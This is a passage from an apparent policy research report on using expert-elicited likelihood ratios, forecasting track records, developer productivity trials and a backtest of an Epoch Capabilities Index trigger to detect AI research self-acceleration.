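| | AI-written code | Research speed at fixed compute |
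|---|---|---|
| Importance points | 40 | 10 |
| Probability of a high reading with self-acceleration | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a high reading without it | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a high reading | 1.12 | 6 |
| Log weight of a high reading | 0.11 | 1.79 |
| Log weight of a low reading | −1.10 | −0.81 |

The log weight is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. AI-written code gets four times as many points as research speed, but a high reading of research speed has about 16 times the log weight of a high reading of AI-written code.

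The expert had reason to give AI-written code 40 points, since it may well be central to self-acceleration. But several leading companies already say that AI writes most of their new code, so she would expect a high reading whether or not self-acceleration is happening. A low reading would tell her more, as the last row shows. She considers AI-written code close to a precondition for self-acceleration, so if AI were writing little of a company's code, that would be stronger evidence against self-acceleration than slow research would be.

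A weighted sum can't express this very well. With 40 percent of the weight on AI-written code, the composite would be fairly high in nearly every quarter, and a doubling of research speed might hardly move it. Swing weighting would reduce the problem because the share of AI-written code has little room left to rise. But experts still wouldn't be asked how often research speed would look this high without self-acceleration, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

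### Asking for both probabilities

The direct remedy is to ask experts for the two probabilities instead of points. The analyst must first define the event and the reading precisely enough that two people would agree on whether each had occurred. She can then ask the expert to imagine 100 companies in which self-acceleration began six months ago and estimate how many would show a high reading. Next, she asks the same about 100 companies in which it has not begun. For a second indicator, she repeats both questions but asks the expert to assume that the first indicator is already high, so that the expert doesn't count the same evidence twice.

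If the expert says that research speed would be high in 10 of the 100 ordinary companies and 60 of the others, the analyst can check the 10 against past quarters, but the 60 is only the expert's opinion.

This uncertainty may not matter for every decision. If the expert would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.8 in place of 0.6, the log weight of research speed lies between 1.10 and 2.08. That whole range is far above 0.11, so an analyst could be reasonably confident that a high reading of research speed deserves more weight than a high reading of AI-written code, without knowing how much more.

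Disagreement between experts is harder to deal with. Suppose a second expert agrees about the 0.1 but thinks a chip shortage would keep a high reading from being any more likely during self-acceleration. Her ratio is then 1, which makes the indicator worthless to her. Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a ratio of 3.5, and averaging their log weights gives about 2.4, but neither expert believes either number.

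### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a procedure in which forecasters estimate how probable the event would be after a given indicator reading, rather than how probable the reading would be if the event happened. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events at least 10 percent likely to happen that would greatly change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters who thought extinction very unlikely spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used quick ratings to cut the list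 to 13. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 experts who were worried about AI each answered a few.

Three numbers are enough to score a question. They are the probability of the final outcome, P(U); the probability that the answer to the question is yes, P(c); and the probability of the outcome if it is, P(U | c). Together they fix P(U | not c), the probability of the outcome if the answer is no. The score, which the researchers call value of information, is the average size of the change in belief:

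VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The researchers divide the score by the highest possible score, which a question would earn if it settled the outcome completely. In the invented example above, with a starting probability of 5 percent for self-acceleration, AI-written code scores 1.2 percent and research speed scores 17 percent. Research speed still scores much higher because the score reflects low readings as well as high ones.

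Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular ones from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). But the two groups valued quite different things. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel or similar | 3.55 | 1.26 |
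| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14 | 4.19 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 0.37 | 14.71 |

With four to eight answers per question, a single answer can change these averages a lot. One superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.55. This person gave the event a 0.5 percent probability but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The other superforecasters thought the event much more likely and, on average, would not have changed their probability of extinction. The quick first round also filtered the experts' questions poorly. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had drawn at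 random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

That superforecaster's answers also show why this score should not be used directly as a weight. Moving from 0.1 to 10 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 111, so this person would treat the event as very strong evidence if it occurred. The value of information is a good guide to which indicators to track, because it accounts for how likely they are to show anything. Once a reading arrives, its weight should come from the likelihood ratio.

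McCaslin and colleagues also tried to account for overlap between indicators. Seven superforecasters took the four best questions and gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of yes and no. If all four answers were yes, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times its starting level, and if all were no, it would be 0.3 times that level. Asking about whole combinations avoids assuming that indicators are independent. But the number of combinations doubles with each new indicator, so ten indicators would need 1,024.

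The superforecasters' average baseline probability of extinction rose from 0.25 percent in the main survey to 0.94 percent in the survey of combinations some months later, because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself could have caused these increases.

A version for self-acceleration would only need a different final question, which could ask about a date much sooner than 2100. The scores would still measure what would change the experts' minds, and only the outcome could show whether those changes were right.

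### Tying indicators to scenarios

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from three scenarios for how relations between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry might develop by 2025. Page and her colleagues broke each scenario down into predictors, such as rising tension between the two countries, and chose measurable quantities for each. They then asked a crowd of forecasters where those quantities were heading.

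The unit of measurement is the "trend departure", the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data, divided by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. The crowd expected trade between the United States and China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. This is a sensible way to put different indicators on a common scale, and it needs only data from ordinary times.

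The four measures of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with a simple average of 0.6. Page and colleagues show that giving trade half of the weight and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace a tenth would raise the average to 0.8. They chose these weights by hand as an illustration and did not elicit them from anyone.

They also declined to combine the predictors into a single score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight. Their figures support that decision. They concluded that the results favoured two scenarios in which tension rises and counted against "Virtually Integrated", in which tension falls and technology companies work remotely. But remote software jobs had a departure of 5.2 in that pandemic year, while no other predictor exceeded 0.6. An unweighted average of each scenario's predictors, with those that point away from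 it counted as negative, would put Virtually Integrated first with about 0.9. An AI index could go wrong in the same way if one indicator jumped for reasons unrelated to AI acceleration.

CSET later compared crowd forecasts with the outcomes of 16 such questions and found early signs that the crowd might be good at spotting departures from a trend. That would help a regulator anticipate an indicator's movement, but the regulator would still have to decide what the movement meant.

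A follow-up project by CSET separates these two problems. It asked 17 people with a stake in the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley for forecasts, and also asked how each factor would affect the relationship. The optimists, who expected the relationship to improve, forecast higher revenue for big technology companies than the pessimists, who did not. CSET could compare these forecasts with the crowd's, which agreed with the pessimists. But a crowd forecast could not settle whether a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, as nearly half of the optimists and none of the pessimists thought. Experts could easily disagree in this way about how to interpret the number of human researchers at an AI company.

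### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The closest application to AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to translate a benchmark score into a probability of harm. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

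The experts considered a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent. The experts saw five challenges in order of difficulty, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI model could solve. They wrote down their first estimates, discussed them in small groups and then revised them, following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In this protocol, the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings rather than produce agreement, and the analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

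The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misread the task. The discussion had already led one expert to lower an extreme estimate for the easiest challenge from 75 percent to 30. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate for each successive challenge just because it was harder.

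Most of the uncertainty came from disagreement between the two groups. One group thought a model that could solve hard challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought a high score was weak evidence of this, because the challenges are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy. Both groups had the same benchmark data, and more challenges of the same type would not have resolved the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring more directly how much AI helps people with the real task.

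Experts on AI research would probably disagree in the same way. An analyst could show them the hardest research task that a model reliably completes and ask for the probability that progress doubles within a year. Some would conclude that the model can do research, while others would regard the task as a well-specified exercise with quick feedback.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI paper, extends the approach to whole chains of events. It splits the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often they attempt an attack, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, with and without AI, and a computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total risk.

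Self-acceleration could be divided up in a similar way. An expert on evaluations might estimate the probability that AI can do nearly all research tasks, given some benchmark result. A research manager might estimate the probability that no remaining human task is a bottleneck, and a hardware specialist the probability that the supply of chips allows a doubling of progress. Multiplying invented answers of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 gives an overall probability of 12 percent. Each person answers a question they know something about, and disagreements over the total can be traced to particular steps. However, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, and a forgotten step or an alternative route to acceleration would make the total wrong even if the individual answers were good.

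None of these projects elicited weights for an index of AI acceleration. McCaslin and colleagues asked about extinction, SaferAI asked about cyberattacks, and the weights in *Future Indices* were illustrative. The projects provide tested ways of questioning experts, but no weights that a regulator could adopt.

### Weighting the experts themselves

When experts disagree as much as SaferAI's two groups did, a plain average may give too much influence to people who are bad at estimating. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

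For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of being below these values. Over many questions, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below her low value, 45 percent between her low and middle values, 45 percent between her middle and high values, and 5 percent above her high value. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as she did.

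Cooke weights experts by multiplying a calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ranges. For example, two experts might each give ranges for the answers to ten questions. The first has five true answers in each half of her range and none outside it, so her calibration score is about 0.55. The second has three in each half, two below the range and two above it, and scores about 0.10. If the two are equally informative, the first gets about five and a half times the weight of the second. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

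In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 studies, using some of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones.

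This record concerns generalizing from one set of answerable questions to another from the same study. Test questions for AI would have to be about past or near-term events, such as next quarter's benchmark scores or a company's spending on chips. An expert who just extends existing trends could do very well on them and get most of the weight. But her skill is in predicting indicators in ordinary quarters, and she may be no better than anyone else at judging how they would behave during self-acceleration.

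Testing experts on near-term questions can still be useful. A person who gives honest ranges and knows the limits of her knowledge may do the same on unfamiliar questions, and an analyst could reasonably discount someone who is wildly overconfident even about next quarter. This supports using the test to exclude bad estimators, but it gives much less support to giving one competent expert five times the weight of another on a question that neither has ever seen answered.

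## How reliable expert judgement about AI acceleration has been

Nobody can score forecasts of self-acceleration yet, because their deadlines are years away. But researchers have asked experts about self-acceleration directly, and some expert forecasts on related questions have reached their deadlines and can now be checked.

### What experts expect

The most direct forecasts come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, much like the "effective" scale in Anthropic's policy.

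The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. METR concludes that this one observation would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups.

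It would resolve the disagreement about the probability, but the two groups disagree about the weight. Moving from 8 to 18 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, or 4 decibans. Moving from 20 to 20.5 percent implies a ratio of 1.03, which is about a tenth of a deciban and far below what Good thought a person could notice. So the superforecasters give the indicator a moderate weight and the experts give it practically none. (These ratios come from group medians, and individual forecasters may hold quite different ones.)

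Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI systems beating human performance on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many of them expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. They disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. The pilot's experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

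The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how an acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap did not close when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. Even if they agreed on every indicator's weight, they would therefore probably disagree about how much harm a missed acceleration would do, and so about where to set a trigger's threshold.

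METR calls these results only suggestive. Just one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and the participants' written reasons suggest that some understood the definition of acceleration differently from others.

Interviews give more of the reasoning but fewer numbers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, all who accepted out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to this automation through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

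The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Coding ability came up eight times, and demonstrations of autonomous research, or "existence proofs", came up five times. Three people mentioned a large productivity gain for researchers, such as tenfold. One suggested existence proof was success in mathematics competitions, and an OpenAI model had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. The answers can therefore supply candidate indicators, but a candidate may be met without settling anything.

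Answers to one interview question affect how much weight public benchmarks should get. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could accelerate AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. In the earlier example, a jump in public scores had a ratio of 6 for open acceleration and 0.5 for hidden acceleration. If a regulator left out the participants who thought it would depend on circumstances and treated the remaining shares as probabilities, the overall ratio would be about 2.1. That estimate would depend on only 14 people, whom the interviewers did not choose at random. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through recommendations. The two earlier interview studies they cite had eight and five participants.

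### Forecasts that have come due

The longest record comes from a forecasting tournament in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities they gave to the results that language models achieved on three benchmarks.

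| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The institute now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and the same thing has happened there. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

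Describing the result as "five years early" makes the miss look larger than it was. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models may score lower on later sets, although the forecasting question will count at least the 33 percent already achieved. A reader also commented on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 hard problems. Earlier models had each solved only one, though they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two, so the forecast was still too low by roughly three problems.

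The time horizon forecasts have held up better so far. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the best time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. The best value when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, but Mythos covered most of that increase within three weeks. Its value was still below the experts' median, so it doesn't show that they were wrong, but it does suggest that they expected too little progress in the rest of the year.

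Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, so shifting every expert forecast upwards would not be a safe correction. In a randomized trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology, some with internet access only and some with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second to complete all three core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 6.6 and 5.2 percent did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

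Forecasters underestimated how well models would score on tests and overestimated how much they would help people with practical work. A handful of questions cannot establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, experts who overestimate how well test scores translate into real work will give benchmarks too much weight.

Expert opinion also changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Differences in wording can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. Weights from experts may be no more stable, so a regulator who elicited them once and kept them for five years could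 be using opinions that the experts no longer held.

### When experts disagree about how research works

Better forecasters would not necessarily agree on the weights. In July 2025, CSET brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of AI research in mind.

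Toner and colleagues describe four such models. In the first, the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then far beyond. In the second, the loop weakens and progress peters out. In the third, named after Amdahl's law in computer science, progress is held back by the activities AI cannot do, such as setting the research direction, an example from Chan and colleagues. In the fourth, automation keeps revealing new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central to progress, which may still be very fast.

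Their main finding is that new data may not settle which model is right, because each camp can explain away evidence against it. Suppose AI systems struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer, and expects the problem to disappear once that software improves. If AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of the rest. The person who expects slow progress may think that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI will only reach the next obstacle sooner.

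The camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same reading because they assign it different likelihood ratios. Suppose the share of research tasks that AI does at a company jumps within a year. Both camps start with a 5 percent probability of self-acceleration and agree that such a jump happens in 20 percent of ordinary years. The fast camp thinks it would happen in 80 percent of years with self-acceleration. The slow camp puts that figure at 5 percent, because it thinks that real acceleration would require AI to master vague work that is hard to check, which would take time, and that a sudden jump usually means the company has handed over easy tasks.

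| | Fast camp | Slow camp | Averaging their log weights | Averaging their probabilities of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Probability of self-acceleration after the jump | 17% | 1.3% | 5% | 10% |

Averaging the log weights removes the indicator from the composite, as if everyone agreed that it was worthless. Averaging the probabilities gives it a moderate weight, as if everyone agreed that it was moderately useful. Either way, someone who saw only the composite would not know that one camp was becoming alarmed and the other reassured.

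The jump is also weak evidence about which camp is right. The fast camp gave it an overall probability of 23 percent (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), and the slow camp gave it 19 percent, so a neutral observer should shift the odds towards the fast camp by a factor of only 1.2. But the camps' own probabilities, which started out equal, now differ by a factor of 13. A second, independent indicator with the same ratios would take them to 46 and 0.3 percent, so more data can widen the disagreement much faster than it helps to show which camp is right.

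Even researchers at the same organisation can disagree. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him.

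A regulator could calculate and publish a separate composite for each camp instead of averaging the weights. If both composites passed the threshold, the case for a burdensome response would not depend on which theory of research was correct. If only one did, a less burdensome response, such as requiring more data, might still be worthwhile.

Toner and colleagues still think that collecting indicators would be highly valuable, and some indicators might help to test the theories. If human researchers repeatedly have to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that supports the fourth model. An observer could also track how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, generating ideas, and setting research strategy. But Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two, where the camps disagree most.

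### How developers judge their own speed

Researchers inside AI companies could avoid some of these theoretical disputes by reporting how much faster they work with AI. METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to doubt such reports. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Yet the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

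A constant error of this kind would do little harm to a warning system. If researchers always overstated their speed-up by 40 points, the error would cancel out when the regulator compared each quarter's answers with earlier ones. The trial covered only 16 developers in early 2025, so it can't show whether the error stays constant as AI tools improve.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

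METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may do different work, but they also know about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favours the view that this made their answers more accurate. If so, the indicator can change because of what researchers have read about AI, even if the research itself hasn't changed. A widely reported trial could lower the readings across the industry, and excitement about AI could raise them.

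METR suggests that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers may find it easier to imagine what a team would have produced without AI, though nobody has yet checked their answers against a trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, so its sample was far from random.

Trials don't rely on self-reports, but they can still be inconclusive. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the results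 as very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

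METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, because the developers and tasks missing from its trial are the ones AI helps most. It also expects this bias to grow as AI improves, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up most when the speed-up was largest. A regulator who had learned the trial's usual error in ordinary quarters would therefore correct too little during an intelligence explosion.

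### Whether bad forecasts mean bad weights

Expert weights have a reasonable defence against most of this record. A forecaster can be wrong by years about when AI will complete eight-hour tasks and still be right that time horizons matter more than the number of researchers. Dawes made a similar distinction when he argued that people are good at choosing variables and bad at combining them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a forum post, looked separately at tasks in METR's second trial that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI sped those up by an estimated 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even though the earlier group had misjudged whether it helped at all.

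In the laboratory trial, too, the median virologist was further off than the median forecaster on success rates but closer on the effect of language models, which is closer to what setting a weight requires. The median virologist predicted success rates of 30 percent without language models and 40 percent with them, both much too high. Those predictions imply that language models would multiply success by 1.3, while the median forecaster's imply 2.25. The measured ratio was about 0.8 and statistically indistinguishable from 1.

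This defence works less well for likelihood ratios, because a ratio has a level forecast in its denominator. An expert who underestimates ordinary progress will think a high benchmark score is rare without self-acceleration and will give it too much weight when it arrives, which produces false alarms. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the eventual MATH result a probability of 9.3 percent. If an alarm had used that figure as the denominator, the likelihood ratio could have been as high as 11, even though the result arrived without any agreed episode of self-acceleration.

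A regulator can take some of these denominators from past data, but still needs experts for the numerators. The median forecaster's 2.25 in the laboratory trial was a wrong answer to a similar question, how much a cause would change a result. The evidence so far gives some reason to trust experts to pick indicators and say which way they point, at least where the rival camps agree, but no good reason to trust them on whether a ratio is 3 or 6.

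Researchers could test this skill more directly by asking experts to predict the results of productivity trials from benchmark scores. METR's *研究笔记*, a list of its research notes, describes a suitable trial that METR has piloted. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Giving everyone the same task stops people from holding back work they would hate to do with the weaker tool. Experts could see both models' benchmark scores beforehand and predict how much more the participants with the stronger model would achieve. After a few dozen trials, a regulator would know whose judgements about the link between benchmarks and research speed deserve weight, but only for the range of speeds the trials had covered.

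## Candidate triggers applied to data from 2019 to 2026

A backtest applies a trigger to past data and records when it would have fired. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what self-acceleration would look like, but it needs several years of data on each indicator, which few indicators have.

### Which series go back far enough

METR's time horizons start earliest. METR estimates each one by fitting a curve to how a model's success rate falls as software tasks get longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists METR's original estimates for 33 models. They run from about two seconds for GPT-2 in November 2019 to nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The list has no model released between the end of May 2020 and March 2023. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of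 Frontier AI Models* warns that some releases may never get a measurement.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Its table of record-setting models, which uses data from 1 September 2026, lists 18 overall records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This edition leaves out models released before 2023, so the first 12-month gain a trigger can use is the one from March 2023 to March 2024.

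The other candidates are narrower or have patchier data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, which cover a single skill. The only data on the share of code that AI writes come from the companies' own statements.

### A trigger on Epoch's index

Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of progress as the event, and the same idea makes a simple trigger for the ECI. Epoch estimates that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. If R(t) is the highest score that any model has reached by date t, the trigger is:

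fire when R(t) − R(t − 12 months) is at least 16

The table applies this to Epoch's records and shows the main dates. The reading changes when a new model sets a record or when an old record turns one year old and becomes the point of comparison.

| Date | What changed | Record | Record a year earlier | Gain | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-mini | 136.64 | 126.19 | 10.45 | Off |
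| 17 Dec 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | 142.67 | 126.19 | 16.48 | **On** |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 150.00 | 130.00 | 20.00 | On |
| 12 Sep 2025 | o1-mini is a year old | 150.00 | 136.64 | 13.36 | **Off** |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 136.64 | 16.42 | **On** |
| 17 Dec 2025 | o1 is a year old | 155.07 | 142.67 | 12.40 | **Off** |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 142.67 | 15.88 | Off |
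| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 147.06 | 15.42 | Off |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Data end | 162.48 | 150.00 | 12.48 | Off |

The trigger first fires on 17 December 2024 and stays on for almost nine months, then comes on again for 29 days in late 2025. Neither switch-off reflects a slowdown that month. On 12 September 2025, for example, the gain falls by more than 6 points overnight because o1-mini was released exactly a year before.

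The first firing is also less impressive than it looks, because it partly reflects slow progress beforehand. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. In December 2023, GPT-4 still held the record it had set in March, so the "12-month" gain compares two models released 21 months apart. Over 21 months, a gain of 16.48 points is about 9.3 points a year, barely above the baseline.

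With the older table, which Epoch compiled from data up to December 2025, the first date is the same but the trigger is on four times instead of twice:

- 17 December 2024 to 1 March 2025
- 9 April to 24 May 2025
- 10 June to 12 September 2025
- 18 November to 17 December 2025

Part of the difference comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The older table has a single entry for it, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. The newer table has separate entries for a May version with 127.2 points and a September version with 132.7.

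A regulator might try to stop the flickering by responding only after the trigger has stayed on for three months. With the newer table, the response would have come on 17 March 2025. With the older one, it would have come on 10 September 2025, two days before the trigger switched off.

The older table also extends back to December 2021, and the trigger almost fired in that earlier data. On 14 March 2023, the day of GPT-4's release, the 12-month gain was 15.83 points. It dropped to 7.2 the next day, when GPT-3.5 was a year old. If GPT-4 had scored 0.2 points more, the trigger would have fired for a single day. That difference is much smaller than Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score, which is 18 points wide.

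The trigger was off on 1 September 2026, but a model released that month would have needed only 166 points to turn it back on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index by mid-November. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the index, put the company's acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times, just short of a doubling.

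### How Epoch located the April 2024 break

The baseline of 8 points a year comes from an analysis in which Epoch AI looked for a bend in the trend. Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

record = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The record rises by b points a year before τ and by b + c points a year after it. To choose τ, Epoch tried 5,000 dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and fitted the best pair of lines for each. The date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The fitted slopes were 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

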